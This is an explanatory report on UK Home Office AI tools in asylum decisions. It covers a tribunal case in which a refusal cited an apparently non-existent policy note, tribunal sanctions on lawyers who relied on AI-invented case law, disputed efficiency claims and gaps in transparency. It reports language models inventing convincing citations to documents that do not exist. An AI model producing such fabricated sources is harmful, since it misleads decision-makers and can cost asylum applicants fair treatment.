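The Law Platform reports that the Home Office first directed enquiries to an archive that did not contain the CPIN. The department later produced a different document, an unpublished internal Country Information Note (CIN). The CIN contained no general finding that women could return safely to Morocco after a forced marriage or domestic violence. It recorded that child marriage was widespread and that Moroccan law did not explicitly criminalise marital rape. The woman could have used it to support her case.

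The accounts differ on who obtained the internal note. Said A. writes that the Home Office produced it after questions from the court. But RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of the Guardian article, says the newspaper's journalists asked for the missing document. It also says they asked the foreign ministry, which is probably a mistake. The Law Platform says the department had not disclosed the note during the legal proceedings, which fits better with its having been given to journalists. If it was not disclosed in court, the judge ruled without seeing it and could not consider whether the refusal letter had simply misnamed it.

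### What did the judge decide about AI?

The judge's firmest conclusions don't depend on whether AI was involved. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed" and that relying on it was a serious procedural irregularity, which the judge compared to relying on "bogus evidence".

The judge was more careful about AI, writing that the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence" and that if a hallucination was the cause, that would be "an extremely serious failing". Those hallmarks could have another cause, and the press accounts don't list them, so it is hard to tell how much they prove. Style alone would be weak evidence, because refusal letters are formulaic and so is a lot of AI text. The missing document is better evidence, because language models often produce convincing references to documents that don't exist, and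 CPIN titles follow a regular pattern that a model could easily imitate.

The cause may matter little to the woman's appeal. Doughty Street Chambers' *How can the Home Office be prevented from withholding important information* describes a 2014 case, *MM (Sudan)*, in which a judge disbelieved an asylum seeker who said she had asked her solicitors to complain about misunderstandings at her interview. The Home Office had the complaint letter on file but had not sent it to the tribunal. The decision against her could not stand, even though officials may not have realised the letter was important. By the same reasoning, it is unfair to refuse someone asylum because of a note that doesn't exist, whether a chatbot or a careless official put it in the refusal letter.

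The ruling did not give the woman asylum. Her appeal was still open in late July 2026.

A Home Office spokesperson did not directly address the judge's remarks about AI, according to The Law Platform. The spokesperson said the government was restoring order to the asylum system by removing more people with no right to stay, and that officials assess every application individually on the latest available evidence. The statement does not explain where the July 2021 note came from.

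### Could one of the asylum tools have invented it?

The date of the refusal letter would rule out some of the possibilities, but none of the accounts gives it.

| Date of the refusal | Where an AI error could have come from |
|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | Almost certainly nowhere, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT |
| November 2022 to September 2024 | A general chatbot |
| October to December 2024 | A general chatbot, or the policy search tool if the caseworker was one of the 50 in its trial |
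| January to June 2025 | A general chatbot |
| July 2025 onwards | A general chatbot or the policy search tool |

The summary tool is very unlikely to be the source of the document. It summarises interviews rather than country policy, and it went live only eleven weeks before the ruling, which is far too short a time for a refusal and two appeals.

The policy search tool may have been the source, but the timing fits poorly. First-tier appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in 2025. If hers took that long, the Home Office must have refused her claim by about the end of July 2025, even if the Upper Tribunal had ruled the day after she lost. She would also have waited for permission to appeal again and then for a decision, so the refusal probably came months earlier, before most caseworkers had the tool. If her first appeal was faster than average, the refusal could have come later.

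The tool's design is also evidence against this explanation. The tool searches official documents, so it is less likely to invent a whole note than a chatbot with nothing to search, though it could still do so.

A general chatbot fits the known facts better, given the inspectors' evidence that staff had misused such applications in decision letters. Someone who asked a chatbot to write a paragraph on state protection in Morocco could well have received a convincing reference to a note that does not exist. If that happened, suspending the two official tools would not prevent a repeat. It might make one more likely, since caseworkers who lose an approved tool may turn to an unapproved one.

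There are also explanations that don't involve AI. The abbreviations CPIN and CIN differ by one letter, so the caseworker may have meant the internal note and mislabelled it. But the internal note did not support the conclusion in the letter, so the caseworker would also have had to misread or misremember the note.

Or the caseworker may have copied a paragraph from an earlier letter, perhaps about another country, and changed the name to Morocco. The result would look like a hallucination. Such copying could be more serious than a single chatbot error, because other caseworkers might have copied the same paragraph into other refusals.

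Home Office staff made mistakes with country evidence before the department had these tools. Arab News' *UK Home Office rejects Sudan asylum-seeker based on old data* (2023) relays a report in the newspaper Metro that the department refused a Sudanese man's claim using information from 2021, although a civil war had since begun in Sudan. The information was real but out of date, so the case shows carelessness rather than invention.

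The Home Office could probably find out what happened. It knows the date of the letter and who wrote it. It could search other refusals for the same citation, and it says it logs every question caseworkers type into the policy search tool. On the public evidence, the citation more likely came from an unapproved chatbot than from the official tool, but it could also be a human mistake.

### How do tribunals treat lawyers who cite invented cases?

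The Upper Tribunal has dealt severely with lawyers who cite law that AI invented. It does so in Hamid proceedings (named after a 2012 case), where a court makes lawyers explain conduct that may have breached their duties to it.

In 2025 a barrister cited a Court of Appeal judgment that ChatGPT had made up. EIN reports that the Upper Tribunal found he had misused AI and tried to mislead the tribunal, and that it referred him to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. The tribunal also looked into who had hired him and gave him seven days to prove that a firm of solicitors was acting in the case.

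Later that year, another barrister relied on "entirely fictitious" or "wholly irrelevant" cases in an appeal by two sisters from Honduras, according to The Independent's *Lawyer caught using AI in asylum appeal case*. Judge Mark Blundell found it "overwhelmingly likely" that the barrister had used generative AI to draft the grounds of appeal, and that he had tried to hide this. The sisters lost their appeal.

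Lawyers can get into trouble without meaning to deceive anyone. The Upper Tribunal considered two cases together in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* ("UK" is a person's initials), decided in November 2025. In one, an immigration adviser "unknowingly" used fictitious case law from Google's AI Mode, according to Slaughter and May's *Privilege and AI hallucinations*. The adviser had also pasted draft client emails and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT, which the tribunal regards as a breach of client confidentiality. The adviser had already reported the matter to the regulator, so the tribunal made no further referral. In the other case, it referred a supervising solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Legal professionals must make sure their arguments are factually and legally accurate, according to the tribunal's summary of the rule, which EIN reproduces.

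The harshest penalty came from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which on 25 August 2026 struck a man off the Register of Foreign Lawyers after he cited non-existent cases and then used AI again once the first errors had come to light. Lee notes that nobody had accused the man of dishonesty. He also had a criminal conviction, but the tribunal said it would have struck him off for the AI errors alone.

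The number of known incidents is rising quickly. In February 2025, Lee knew of only two or three in the UK. By 28 October 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had 100 entries, of which 21 per cent concerned the First-tier Tribunal and 16 per cent the Upper Tribunal. People representing themselves accounted for 64 per cent and lawyers for 18 per cent. Lee warns that the list includes suspected and disputed incidents, and that an entry does not prove anyone used AI.

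### Is the Home Office held to the same standard?

The judge in the Moroccan case used language as strong as any in the lawyers' cases, but the consequences so far look much milder. A lawyer who cites an invented case has to explain to the tribunal how it came to be cited, may be named in a published decision and can lose their career. In the Moroccan case, there is no report that whoever wrote the refusal letter had to explain anything, or that the judge referred anyone for investigation.

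Part of the difference is legal, because Hamid proceedings enforce lawyers' duties to the court. A caseworker writing to an applicant owes no such duty and has no professional regulator. But the Home Office then defended the refusal before the First-tier Tribunal, where it sends presenting officers, who need not be lawyers. An officer who relies on a non-existent note misleads the judge as much as a barrister who relies on a non-existent case, and could have checked it as easily.

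If an applicant submitted a document that never existed, the caseworker would probably doubt the rest of her account. If the Home Office relies on such a document, it risks losing the appeal, which is a real penalty, but only if the applicant appeals and somebody notices that the document doesn't exist.

Canada's Federal Court has dealt with a similar mistake. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that an adjudicator used a non-existent citation when removing refugee status from a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The judge said the error undermined the decision. As in the Moroccan case, the court focused on whether the decision could stand.

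### How the Open Rights Group has used the case

In a social media post, Open Rights Group wrote that "AI hallucinated a document that led to an asylum application being denied", but the judge had only raised this as a possibility. ORG then complained that applicants don't know about "opaque AI tools" and promoted its legal opinion on the Home Office's use of AI, so a reader could easily think that one of the official tools had invented the document.

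ORG left the case out of the eight main findings of its October report. That was sensible, since those findings concern the two official tools.

The case does support one of ORG's arguments, whatever the source of the note. The Home Office's main defence is that trained people make the decisions, but here a caseworker and a judge both missed a false reference. The Upper Tribunal discovered it only because the refusal letter named a document that nobody could find.

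## Have the tools made asylum decisions faster?

Nobody has published evidence that the tools have made asylum decisions faster. Ministers base their claims about speed on the 2024 trial, and the Home Office has released no measurements of time saved since the tools went live. ORG looked in official data for signs of improvement and found that caseworkers had made fewer decisions since April 2026 and that applicants had waited longer for a decision after their interviews. But so much else changed in the asylum system over the same period that the tools' effect can't be determined from these figures.

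### Where does "44 years" come from?

In April 2025, Chambers reported in *AI deployed to reduce asylum backlog*, on the website of the radio station LBC, that the tools would save up to an hour on each of more than 90,000 waiting cases, which "equates to nearly 44 years of working time". Campbell writes that the government briefed the media with this figure, though Chambers does not attribute it to any minister or official.

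George Shirley, who ran asylum operations at the Home Office, gave LBC the figures behind the projected time savings. At the end of December 2024, 90,686 cases were waiting for an initial decision. The summary tool would save 23 minutes per case and the policy search tool 37 minutes, which adds up to an hour per case, or 90,686 hours in total. That is 43.6 years of work for one person working 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year.

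Staff don't work 52 weeks a year, so the saving would be closer to 55 years of staff time. If the department had 2,000 caseworkers, each would save only about 45 hours, or little more than a week's work, over the whole backlog.

The calculation assumes that every waiting case would go through both tools and that each tool would save as much time as it did in the trial. It leaves out time spent checking the summaries and treats "up to an hour" as an hour every time. Tapp (2026) was more careful in *Immigration*, a ministerial answer to Parliament in February, describing the pilot as "suggesting that up to an hour can be saved per case".

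Most of that backlog was also gone before caseworkers had used both tools for long. Only 32,401 cases were waiting at the end of June 2026, two months after the summary tool went live. The same calculation gives less than 16 years for those cases.

### Did decisions really fall by 42 per cent?

According to EIN, ORG found that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time from substantive interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. EIN does not give the counts behind either percentage.

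The official annual figures below look very different. They come from the Home Office and from the Electronic Immigration Network's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* (2026). The rounded figures for the earlier year are calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Number of people | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed asylum | about 109,000 | 85,891 | −21% |
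| Received an initial decision | about 114,000 | 115,872 | +2% |
| Granted protection or other leave | about 54,000 | 42,394 | −21% |
| Refused | about 60,000 | 73,478 | +23% |
| Waiting at the end of June | about 91,000 | 40,168 | −56% |

A 2 per cent rise over the year is consistent with ORG's claim, because an annual total can rise despite a sharp fall in the last three months. Another official count suggests there was such a fall. Between 2 March and 30 June 2026, the Home Office granted protection to 8,464 people, or about 70 a day. Over the previous eight months, it had granted protection or other leave to about 139 people a day. Refusals may have fallen less than grants, so these counts don't confirm the 42 per cent figure, but they make a large drop in decisions quite believable.

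The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026), published on 26 November, gives the newest official figure, "96,000 claims decided in the last year". It is unclear whether this counts people or claims, which can each cover a whole family. In the year to June, 115,872 people received decisions, probably on about 94,000 claims. The annual total has fallen by about 20,000 since June if the new figure counts people, but has hardly changed if it counts claims.

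ORG's figure for waiting times is harder to check because the Home Office's summary of its asylum statistics covers how many people receive decisions, but not how long they wait for them after their interviews.

### Why might caseworkers have made fewer decisions?

Spring 2025 was an unusually busy baseline. The Home Office had paused some claims under the Illegal Migration Act and restarted them after the law changed in July 2024. Decisions rose from the last quarter of that year. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) records that the government also committed in December 2024 to clearing the backlog. A year later, caseworkers had far fewer claims left to decide.

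New claims were falling too. Between 2 March and 30 June 2026, 22,234 people claimed asylum, or about 5,600 a month, compared with an average of about 7,200 a month over the full year. Once a department has cleared most of its backlog, the number of decisions it can make depends increasingly on how many people apply. The queue was 41,000 in the Home Office's November figures, slightly higher than in June, so by then it was no longer shrinking.

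This can't be the whole explanation, because caseworkers had not run out of claims. The number of grants and the year's grant rate suggest that they were deciding roughly 5,600 people's claims a month in the spring. At that rate, the 40,168 people still waiting represented about seven months of work, although some would not yet have had the interview that a caseworker usually needs to decide a claim.

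The work itself may also have become slower for reasons that have nothing to do with AI:

- **More refusals:** The grant rate fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and for Syrians it fell from 98 to 10 per cent. A refusal probably takes longer to write than a grant, since the caseworker has to give reasons that could stand up on appeal.
- **New rules:** Most people who claimed asylum on or after 2 March 2026 and succeed receive 30 months' permission to stay instead of five years. Caseworkers therefore have to apply different rules depending on the date of the claim.
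- **Staffing:** Caseworkers leave at a high rate, and their replacements need time to learn the job. The department has also been reorganising, and a transcript from UK Parliament records the introduction of the head of a "new asylum group" to a committee of MPs.
- **Quality:** In August and September 2025, a Home Office team sampled 47 grants and found that 37 had insufficient evidence for a decision, according to the inspector's findings quoted by EIN. If managers then asked caseworkers to gather more evidence, slower decisions might be better ones.

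It is unclear how much each of these mattered. The dates also make it hard to blame the tools. All caseworkers got policy search in July 2025, and they kept making decisions at a high rate for months afterwards. The summary tool went live on 27 April 2026, almost four weeks into the period ORG examined. A count that begins eight weeks before that launch shows the slowdown in grants.

The same dates weaken the case that the tools shortened the queue. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported that the number of people waiting had halved, alongside the government's estimate of an hour saved per case. But by the end of 2025, four months before the summary tool went live, the queue had already fallen from about 91,000 people to 64,000, a figure reported by ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations. Fewer asylum claims also contributed to the fall. If as many people had claimed asylum in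 the latest year as in the year before, the queue would have fallen by about 28,000 instead of 51,000. *Asylum statistics*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Kirk-Wade, 2026), counts cases rather than people and shows the queue shrinking since it peaked at 134,000 in June 2023.

### How can the average wait rise if nobody works more slowly?

An average waiting time covers only the claims that caseworkers decided in a given period, so it depends on which claims they chose. Suppose recent claims take 10 weeks from interview to decision, and old, difficult ones take 50. If one decision in five is on an old claim, the average is 18 weeks. If caseworkers then decide more of the old claims, so that these make up one decision in three, the average rises by about 30 per cent, to just over 23 weeks, although neither type takes longer than before.

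Something like this may have happened as the Home Office worked through its backlog. It was certainly deciding claims of very different ages. Of the 8,464 people granted protection between March and June 2026, 1,708 received the new 30-month permission, so they had applied on or after 2 March. This means at least a fifth of the successful applicants got a decision within four months of claiming, while others had been waiting since before the rules changed.

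Comparisons with earlier years can also mislead. According to AIDA, the Home Office granted many claims without a substantive interview during a backlog clearance that ended in December 2023, and interviews have since become more common. Those quick grants raised the number of decisions, but they can't be counted in the average wait between interview and decision.

ORG used its figures to question whether the tools had delivered the promised efficiency. Decisions haven't risen since the summary tool arrived, so a minister can't cite a rise as evidence that the tools have made the system faster. But the figures don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, and caseworkers might have decided even fewer claims without them.

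### Why doesn't an hour saved make the process an hour faster?

The trial measured how long caseworkers spent on two tasks. An asylum claim involves much more than those tasks, and most of the time nobody is working on it.

Interviews last about two hours on average, and caseworkers in the trial who had no summary spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript. Angela Eagle, then the asylum minister, told LBC that the search tool could cut "nearly half" of the time spent searching policy notes. If a saving of 37 minutes is nearly half, the full search takes at least 74 minutes. Together, the three tasks take roughly four and a half hours, not counting time spent writing the decision or dealing with further evidence. An hour's saving is less than a quarter of that time and a smaller share of all the work on a case.

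The effect on the applicant's wait could be smaller still. Suppose the woman with the leaflets waits 20 weeks after her interview because her file is in a queue, her solicitor is getting a medical report and her caseworker has resigned. Reading the transcript 23 minutes faster would noticeably shorten her wait only if caseworkers used the saved time to decide more claims each week, and so reached hers sooner.

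Caseworkers who finish their reading early may not be able to make decisions faster. If the department is short of interpreters, for example, they still can't hold more interviews. They might also spend the time checking the summary, opening the full country note or writing a better decision. Some of these would be good uses of the time, but they wouldn't appear in the statistics as faster decisions.

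### Have the tools led to more appeals?

A quick refusal saves little time if a judge later overturns it. Unresolved asylum appeals reached a record 90,341 at the end of June 2026, more than 17 times the number at the start of the decade (Jones, 2026, *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*).

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows that the First-tier Tribunal received 20 per cent fewer asylum appeals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, and closed 43 per cent more. The backlog still grew because the tribunal received about 11,700 appeals and closed only about 8,800. WIRED reported that appeals had risen sharply, which describes the backlog better than it describes recent new cases.

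Most of the increase in the appeals backlog came before the summary tool. ECRE reported that the backlog exceeded 80,000 by the end of 2025, up 91 per cent in a year. The simplest explanation is that the Home Office refused more people. An expert quoted in *Asylum appeal backlog at record high, new figures show* described the number as "shifting from one backlog to another". Imran Hussain of the Refugee Council instead blamed "poor-quality decision-making". Both could be right, since more refusals would produce more appeals even if the decisions were no worse, and poor refusals give people a better reason to appeal.

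The share of asylum appeals that succeed has fallen slightly. Judges allowed 39 per cent of the appeals they decided in April to June 2026. The rate was 40 per cent in the previous quarter, down from 43 per cent a year earlier, according to *UK's asylum backlog soars to record high* in The Sun (Creed, 2026). All three rates are above the 33 per cent that Kirk-Wade gives for 2004 to 2021.

The tools should not be credited with that small improvement or blamed for the high success rate. Asylum appeals closed in April to June 2026 had taken 72 weeks on average, so a typical one began around the end of 2024, before the Home Office had rolled out either tool. At the same pace, a typical appeal against a refusal made with the help of a live summary would finish in September 2027 at the earliest.

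Even then the comparison may be difficult. If the government's proposed appeals body has replaced the tribunal and allows more or fewer appeals than judges do, the success rate could change even if the quality of the Home Office's decisions hasn't.

### How could the Home Office find out?

The Home Office gave each tool to every caseworker at about the same time, which left no similar group working without it for comparison. It could have learned much more by introducing each tool in stages. It could have paired decision-making units with similar staff experience, workloads and mixes of applicants' nationalities, then randomly chosen one unit in each pair to get the tool six months before the other. A fall in new claims or a change in the rules would have affected both units, so a lasting difference between them would more likely have come from the tool.

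It could still run a similar test by withholding summaries from a random half of new cases for a few months. Applicants would lose nothing they are entitled to, since caseworkers have to read the transcript anyway. For both halves, the department would record:

- the total staff time on each case, including any time spent checking or correcting a summary;
- the number of weeks from interview to decision;
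- the quality of the decision, as marked by reviewers who don't know which cases had summaries;
- whether the applicant appealed, and whether the appeal succeeded.

Unlike in the 2024 trial, cases with faulty summaries would have to stay in the results.

Measuring quality would take the most work. Reviewers would need to mark about 1,600 decisions in each half to have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points in the share of satisfactory decisions. The Home Office's routine checks, at 2 per cent of decisions, would cover fewer than 2,000 in a year. Time savings would be much easier to measure, and the department could have a reliable answer within months, long before the first appeals were over.

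## What has the Home Office disclosed about the tools, and are its answers consistent?

The Home Office has disclosed little about its asylum tools beyond the evaluation of the 2024 trials, and some of its answers conflict. Timing or loose wording explains some of the conflicts, but ministers' statements about monitoring and training are hard to reconcile with other official statements.

### What has the department released?

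By late October 2026, when Illingworth went through the official documents, the position was roughly this:

| Information | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of the trials | The published research note, but not further material behind it |
| Prompt for the summary tool | Nothing |
| Training for caseworkers | Brief descriptions in ministers' answers |
| Results of marking live summaries | Totals and the rule for failing, released on request |
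| Number of summaries produced | Nothing |
| Data protection impact assessments | Redacted copies |
| Equality impact assessments | Nothing |
| Operating procedures | None exists for policy search, and it is unclear whether one exists for summaries |

The Home Office refused five FOI requests on grounds of cost, which for a government department means that answering would take more than 24 hours of staff time. That is believable when the answer is scattered across thousands of case files. Alsherif and Deen don't say why the department refused to release a prompt, but cost would be a poor reason because a prompt is one short document. The other known ground for refusal is confidentiality, which the regulator accepted in June for some of the material behind the evaluation.

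In its wider report on AI at the border, Open Rights Group complains that officials routinely cite national security to refuse information requests or redact documents. Neither of the known grounds for withholding information about the asylum tools is national security, so we can't assume the complaint applies to them.

Publishing the prompt could help outsiders understand why summaries emphasise some facts and omit others. If it includes an instruction to list inconsistencies, every summary will draw the caseworker's attention to reasons for doubt. A prompt that doesn't mention injuries or ill-treatment might explain why a summary leaves out a beating. Advisers could use the prompt to coach applicants on what to say, but it would probably add little to the Home Office's published instructions to interviewers, which already explain at length what the department wants to find out.

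The Home Office has, however, promised to publish an updated equality assessment. On 13 April Norris told Parliament that the department intended to do so once both tools were operational. Eight days later, Norris said it would happen "in due course", after the summary tool was "fully operationalised". The summary tool went live on 27 April, and six months later Illingworth found no published assessment. The trial was too small to check for unfair effects on most groups, so the updated assessment is the obvious place to explain how the department now checks for them.

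The Home Office made no such promise about the data protection assessments, in which it must identify the risks of processing personal information and explain how it will reduce them. Open Rights Group reports that the department has disclosed these only in redacted form. In June, Alsherif and Deen had listed them as unpublished. Both statements can be true, since a department can release a document to one person on request without publishing it.

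Norris admitted in April that no procedure for policy search existed, so the Home Office was not keeping one secret. A procedure could have told caseworkers when they must open the full country note, or what to do if a reply had no references.

### What do applicants know?

Turley wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used" when the department considers their claims, Illingworth reports. The Home Office also confirmed, in an FOI response Illingworth quotes, that during the 2024 pilot it did not tell applicants that it was using AI to summarise their interviews.

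The word "specifically" does not rule out a general statement, such as one in the Home Office's privacy notice for everyone in the immigration system. An applicant could also find the trial evaluation on GOV.UK and learn that the tools exist, but she still wouldn't know whether her own caseworker had used one.

An asylum applicant's lawyer might not know about the tools either. Bot Mutiny reports that Alsherif told WIRED few migrant organisations or legal practitioners were aware of them. This is a campaigner's impression, not a survey finding, but it is plausible because the Home Office doesn't mention the tools in individual cases.

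### What does the AI Playbook require?

The government published its AI Playbook on 10 February 2025. It contains ten principles for departments that use AI. It is guidance, not law, and five of the principles bear most directly on the asylum tools:

- **Principle 1:** staff should know what AI is and what its limits are, including that a language model can produce false statements.
- **Principle 4:** people should have meaningful control at the right stages.
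- **Principle 5:** the department should manage a tool throughout its life, which includes monitoring it after launch.
- **Principle 7:** the department should be open and collaborative, and tell the public where it uses AI.
- **Principle 10:** the department should have the right assurance in place, meaning checks that the tool works as it should.

In March, Open Rights Group announced that its barristers had concluded the Home Office's use of the tools did not meet the AI Playbook's standards. Norris defended the department on 20 April, saying that it follows government guidance but that the pilots "predated the AI Playbook".

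The dates support that, because the last pilot ended in December 2024. But the government had published an earlier guide, the Generative AI Framework for HMG, in January 2024, four months before the first pilot began. The Playbook grew out of the framework, and their principles are very similar, with both including meaningful human control and openness. If the department follows all government guidance, it should have followed the framework during the pilots.

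The tools' live use began after the Playbook came out, and the Home Office has followed it only in part. Caseworkers make the decisions, which provides some human control. Specialists have also marked a sample of live summaries. This is the sort of monitoring that the fifth principle calls for, even if nobody at the Home Office had the Playbook in mind, so ORG's phrase "no effort" is too strong. The department has done much worse on openness.

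### Why are the tools missing from the public register?

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that government departments fill in for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. A completed record describes in plain language what the tool does and why, then gives details such as the supplier, the model, the data, the role of human staff and the risks. The government made the standard compulsory for departments in February 2024 and publishes the records in a searchable collection on GOV.UK.

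According to Illingworth, the Home Office has one entry, about visitor visas. It says the asylum tools are absent because their development began before the standard became compulsory, and that records "are being completed retrospectively".

The first half of that explanation may well be true, since the summary tool was ready for testing by May 2024. It could excuse a late record, but it doesn't explain why policy search still had no record in October 2026, 15 months after every caseworker got access to it. Much of the information required on the form should already be in the evaluation and the data protection assessments, and the department can update a record whenever a tool changes.

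By saying that it is completing the records, the Home Office accepts that the tools belong on the register. It could have argued that they don't because they only assist caseworkers, a point it often stresses.

Illingworth found register entries for summarising tools at other public bodies, namely the schools inspectorate, the courts service and the prosecution service. The Cabinet Office has registered Assist, which helps government press officers and other communicators draft their work. Its record describes more than 50 "pre-built prompts" and the kinds of task they cover. The public can read more about these prompts than about the one used on asylum interviews, which is odd because a mistake in a press release would probably do less harm. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which the Home Office sponsors, has also published the risks of its summarising tool.

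Other parts of government have also left AI systems off the register. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told WIRED that her team had found 11 high-risk systems in use across government but missing from the register, Bot Mutiny reports. The two asylum tools are among them. There could be more, because outsiders can count only the systems they have heard about.

Records for the asylum tools should settle disputes over which model the tools use and which company, if any, built them. Readers would then not have to rely on ORG's documents to decide between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

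### Which answers contradict each other?

Open Rights Group says that ministers' letters and FOI responses give conflicting accounts of caseworkers' training, of how mature the tools are and of how the department has tested them. These are the clearest conflicts in the public statements:

| Subject | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary tool in use? | 20 April 2026: both tools are "in use in asylum casework currently" (Norris) | The same answer: the summary tool "has not yet been rolled out operationally" |
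| Has it launched? | 28 April: it "has not yet been operationalised" (Norris) | 28 April: it became operational on 27 April (Norris) |
| Is monitoring ready? | 21 April: "comprehensive monitoring is in place" (Norris) | 28 April: the approach for the summary tool "is being set out" (Norris) |
| Do specialists test policy search? | 28 April: testing "continues" (Norris) | August: testing has stopped (Turley, in EIN) |
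| Did caseworkers have training on policy search? | 28 April: all had "comprehensive training" before launch (Norris) | 2025: managers told inspectors about a "lack of awareness" |
| How mature is policy search? | 13 April: "fully rolled out" (Norris) | By October: no audit, because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration" (Illingworth) |

The contradiction over the launch looks like the most serious one, but it matters least. On 28 April, Norris answered four questions about the tools with two texts. The text used for the two questions from 20 April said that the summary tool was not yet operational. The text used for the two from 24 April included the words "as of today 27/04". Officials had probably drafted the first text before the launch and not updated it. The answers to the 20 April questions were therefore wrong when Norris gave them, but only by a day.

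The tool went live three days before the end of April 2026. ORG's April date for the roll-out is therefore also consistent with ministers saying, for most of that month, that it had yet to happen. In March, Norris had described the tool as "awaiting operationalisation".

In its answer of 20 April, the Home Office described both tools as "in use" but said one had not been rolled out. This is probably loose wording, as an official might well describe a tool as in use while staff are still testing it.

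The statements about testing policy search may both have been true when ministers made them, since the department could have stopped testing in May, June or July. But in April Norris repeatedly offered this testing as a reason for confidence in the tool. That reason no longer applied once the testing stopped, and MPs learned that it had stopped from Turley's reply to a letter. The regular monitoring that the department described to WIRED in October could, for policy search, consist of little more than an inbox and a log of caseworkers' questions.

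The answers about monitoring are harder to reconcile. On 21 April, Norris named both tools and then said that comprehensive monitoring was in place. A week later, he said the department was still setting out its approach to the summary tool. He may have been thinking only of policy search the first time, but an MP reading that answer would reasonably have concluded that someone was ready to monitor both tools.

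### Did caseworkers receive proper training?

Alsherif and Deen call the training inadequate because Norris cited a generic learning package called "AI for all" without saying how long it was or what it contained. They don't mention that, in the same paragraph, Norris said caseworkers had also received comprehensive training on policy search before its launch.

The conflict with the inspectors' report is more serious. If every caseworker had comprehensive training on policy search before July 2025, managers should not have been telling inspectors later that year about a lack of awareness. The managers blamed the simultaneous roll-out of Microsoft's Copilot, so staff may have been trained on both tools and remembered little about either. The training may also have reached fewer people than Norris believed.

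Even if Norris was right about July 2025, the people who use the tool now may not have received the training. Caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42 per cent a year, so many of those deciding claims in April 2026 must have joined after the launch. Norris did not say what training new recruits receive. In his answers that spring, he also did not describe any training on the summary tool, which is the one with known faults.

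### Too mature to restrict, too new to audit

The most important inconsistency is in the Home Office's explanation for having no independent audit, because it affects the department's actions as well as its statements. "Early deployment" fairly described the summary tool in its first few months, but not policy search, which had been available to every caseworker for more than a year by the autumn.

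Some answers are unhelpful but not contradictory. In June an MP asked whether the Home Office used AI tools to help determine asylum decisions. Both tools were in live use by then, but Norris named neither. He said that AI "helps analyse data", and ended by saying that the department does not use AI "to transcribe asylum interviews or other components of the asylum decision making process". The muddled grammar could lead a hurried reader to think that AI plays no part in the rest of the process. Norris had used the same sentence in April, so it was probably stock wording rather than an attempt to mislead.

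### Is "incompetence" a fair word?

ORG's subtitle is *Errors, Inaccuracies and Home Office Incompetence*, but the contradictory answers are weak evidence of incompetence. In most of them, officials seem to have reused old text without checking it, which is careless but is little evidence of whether the department can run an AI tool.

The way the Home Office introduced the tools is better evidence. It launched the summary tool while still working out how to monitor it, and gave every caseworker the policy search tool without an operating procedure. Its register entries are long overdue.

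The Home Office could reply that it completed its impact assessments before the pilots, tried both tools on a small scale and published the results, including the share of faulty summaries. Running the trials suggests some competence, and publishing the results shows that the department was not purely secretive.

The word also blurs two accusations, secrecy and incompetence. Keeping the prompt and the training materials from the public is a choice that a competent department could make. In its wider report, Open Rights Group accuses the government of "near total secrecy" about AI in the immigration system. A missing register entry could result from either secrecy or incompetence, and outsiders can't tell which.

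ORG also uses the word "careless", which fits the evidence better. The Home Office could answer part of the charge fairly easily by publishing the equality assessments and register entries that it says it is already working on.

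## What other AI is used in UK immigration and border control?

The Home Office also uses or is testing software that picks out couples for sham marriage investigations, suggests which immigration cases officials should deal with next and estimates the age of asylum seekers. At the border, the government uses cameras, drones and satellites to look for people and boats. ORG covered these systems in a second report, published on 27 October 2026, two weeks after its report on the asylum tools. Most of the systems don't appear to use a language model, so they go wrong in different ways than the asylum tools.

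### What does ORG argue in its second report?

In *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi (2026) argues that successive governments have treated migration as a technical problem for AI to fix, and that the AI systems operate in "near-total secrecy". The report draws on published research, interviews with experts and documents the Home Office released under freedom of information law.

The subtitle, *Unpacking the Digital Hostile Environment*, refers to a policy that Theresa May introduced in 2012 as home secretary. Elton (2026), in *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns*, describes the "hostile environment" as a set of policies intended to make everyday life hard for migrants who have no legal right to be in the country. The name fits the sham marriage screening, which the Home Office introduced in 2015 as part of that policy, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism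 (2021). It fits drones and satellites less well, because the government uses them to find people before they reach the country.

Two MPs from different parties wrote forewords. Bell Ribeiro-Addy, who had helped Open Rights Group (ORG) investigate the asylum tools, complained that the Home Office was reluctant to publish documents explaining how it uses AI. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party argued that asylum seekers need to know about an AI system before they can challenge its mistakes. "A quicker wrong decision is not an improvement," he wrote, as quoted in ORG's *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’*.

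Chiusi says the public should demand evidence that AI works before deciding whether to use it. This standard is reasonable, but some of these systems have much more public evidence about them than others.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case prioritising (IPIC) | Immigration records, including health and GPS tag data | A ranked list of cases with a suggested next step | Immigration staff | No |
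| Sham marriage triage | Facts about a couple, such as their age difference | A red or green light | Home Office investigators | No |
| Facial age estimation | A photograph of a face | An estimated age | Officials assessing age | No |
| Phone searches | The contents of a phone | Possible evidence of an immigration offence | Investigators | Unclear |
| Live facial recognition | Camera images and a list of wanted people | An alert when a face seems to match | Officers at the scene | No |
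| Drones, satellites and towers | Images and other sensor data | Possible sightings of boats or people | Border staff | Unclear |

### How does IPIC choose cases?

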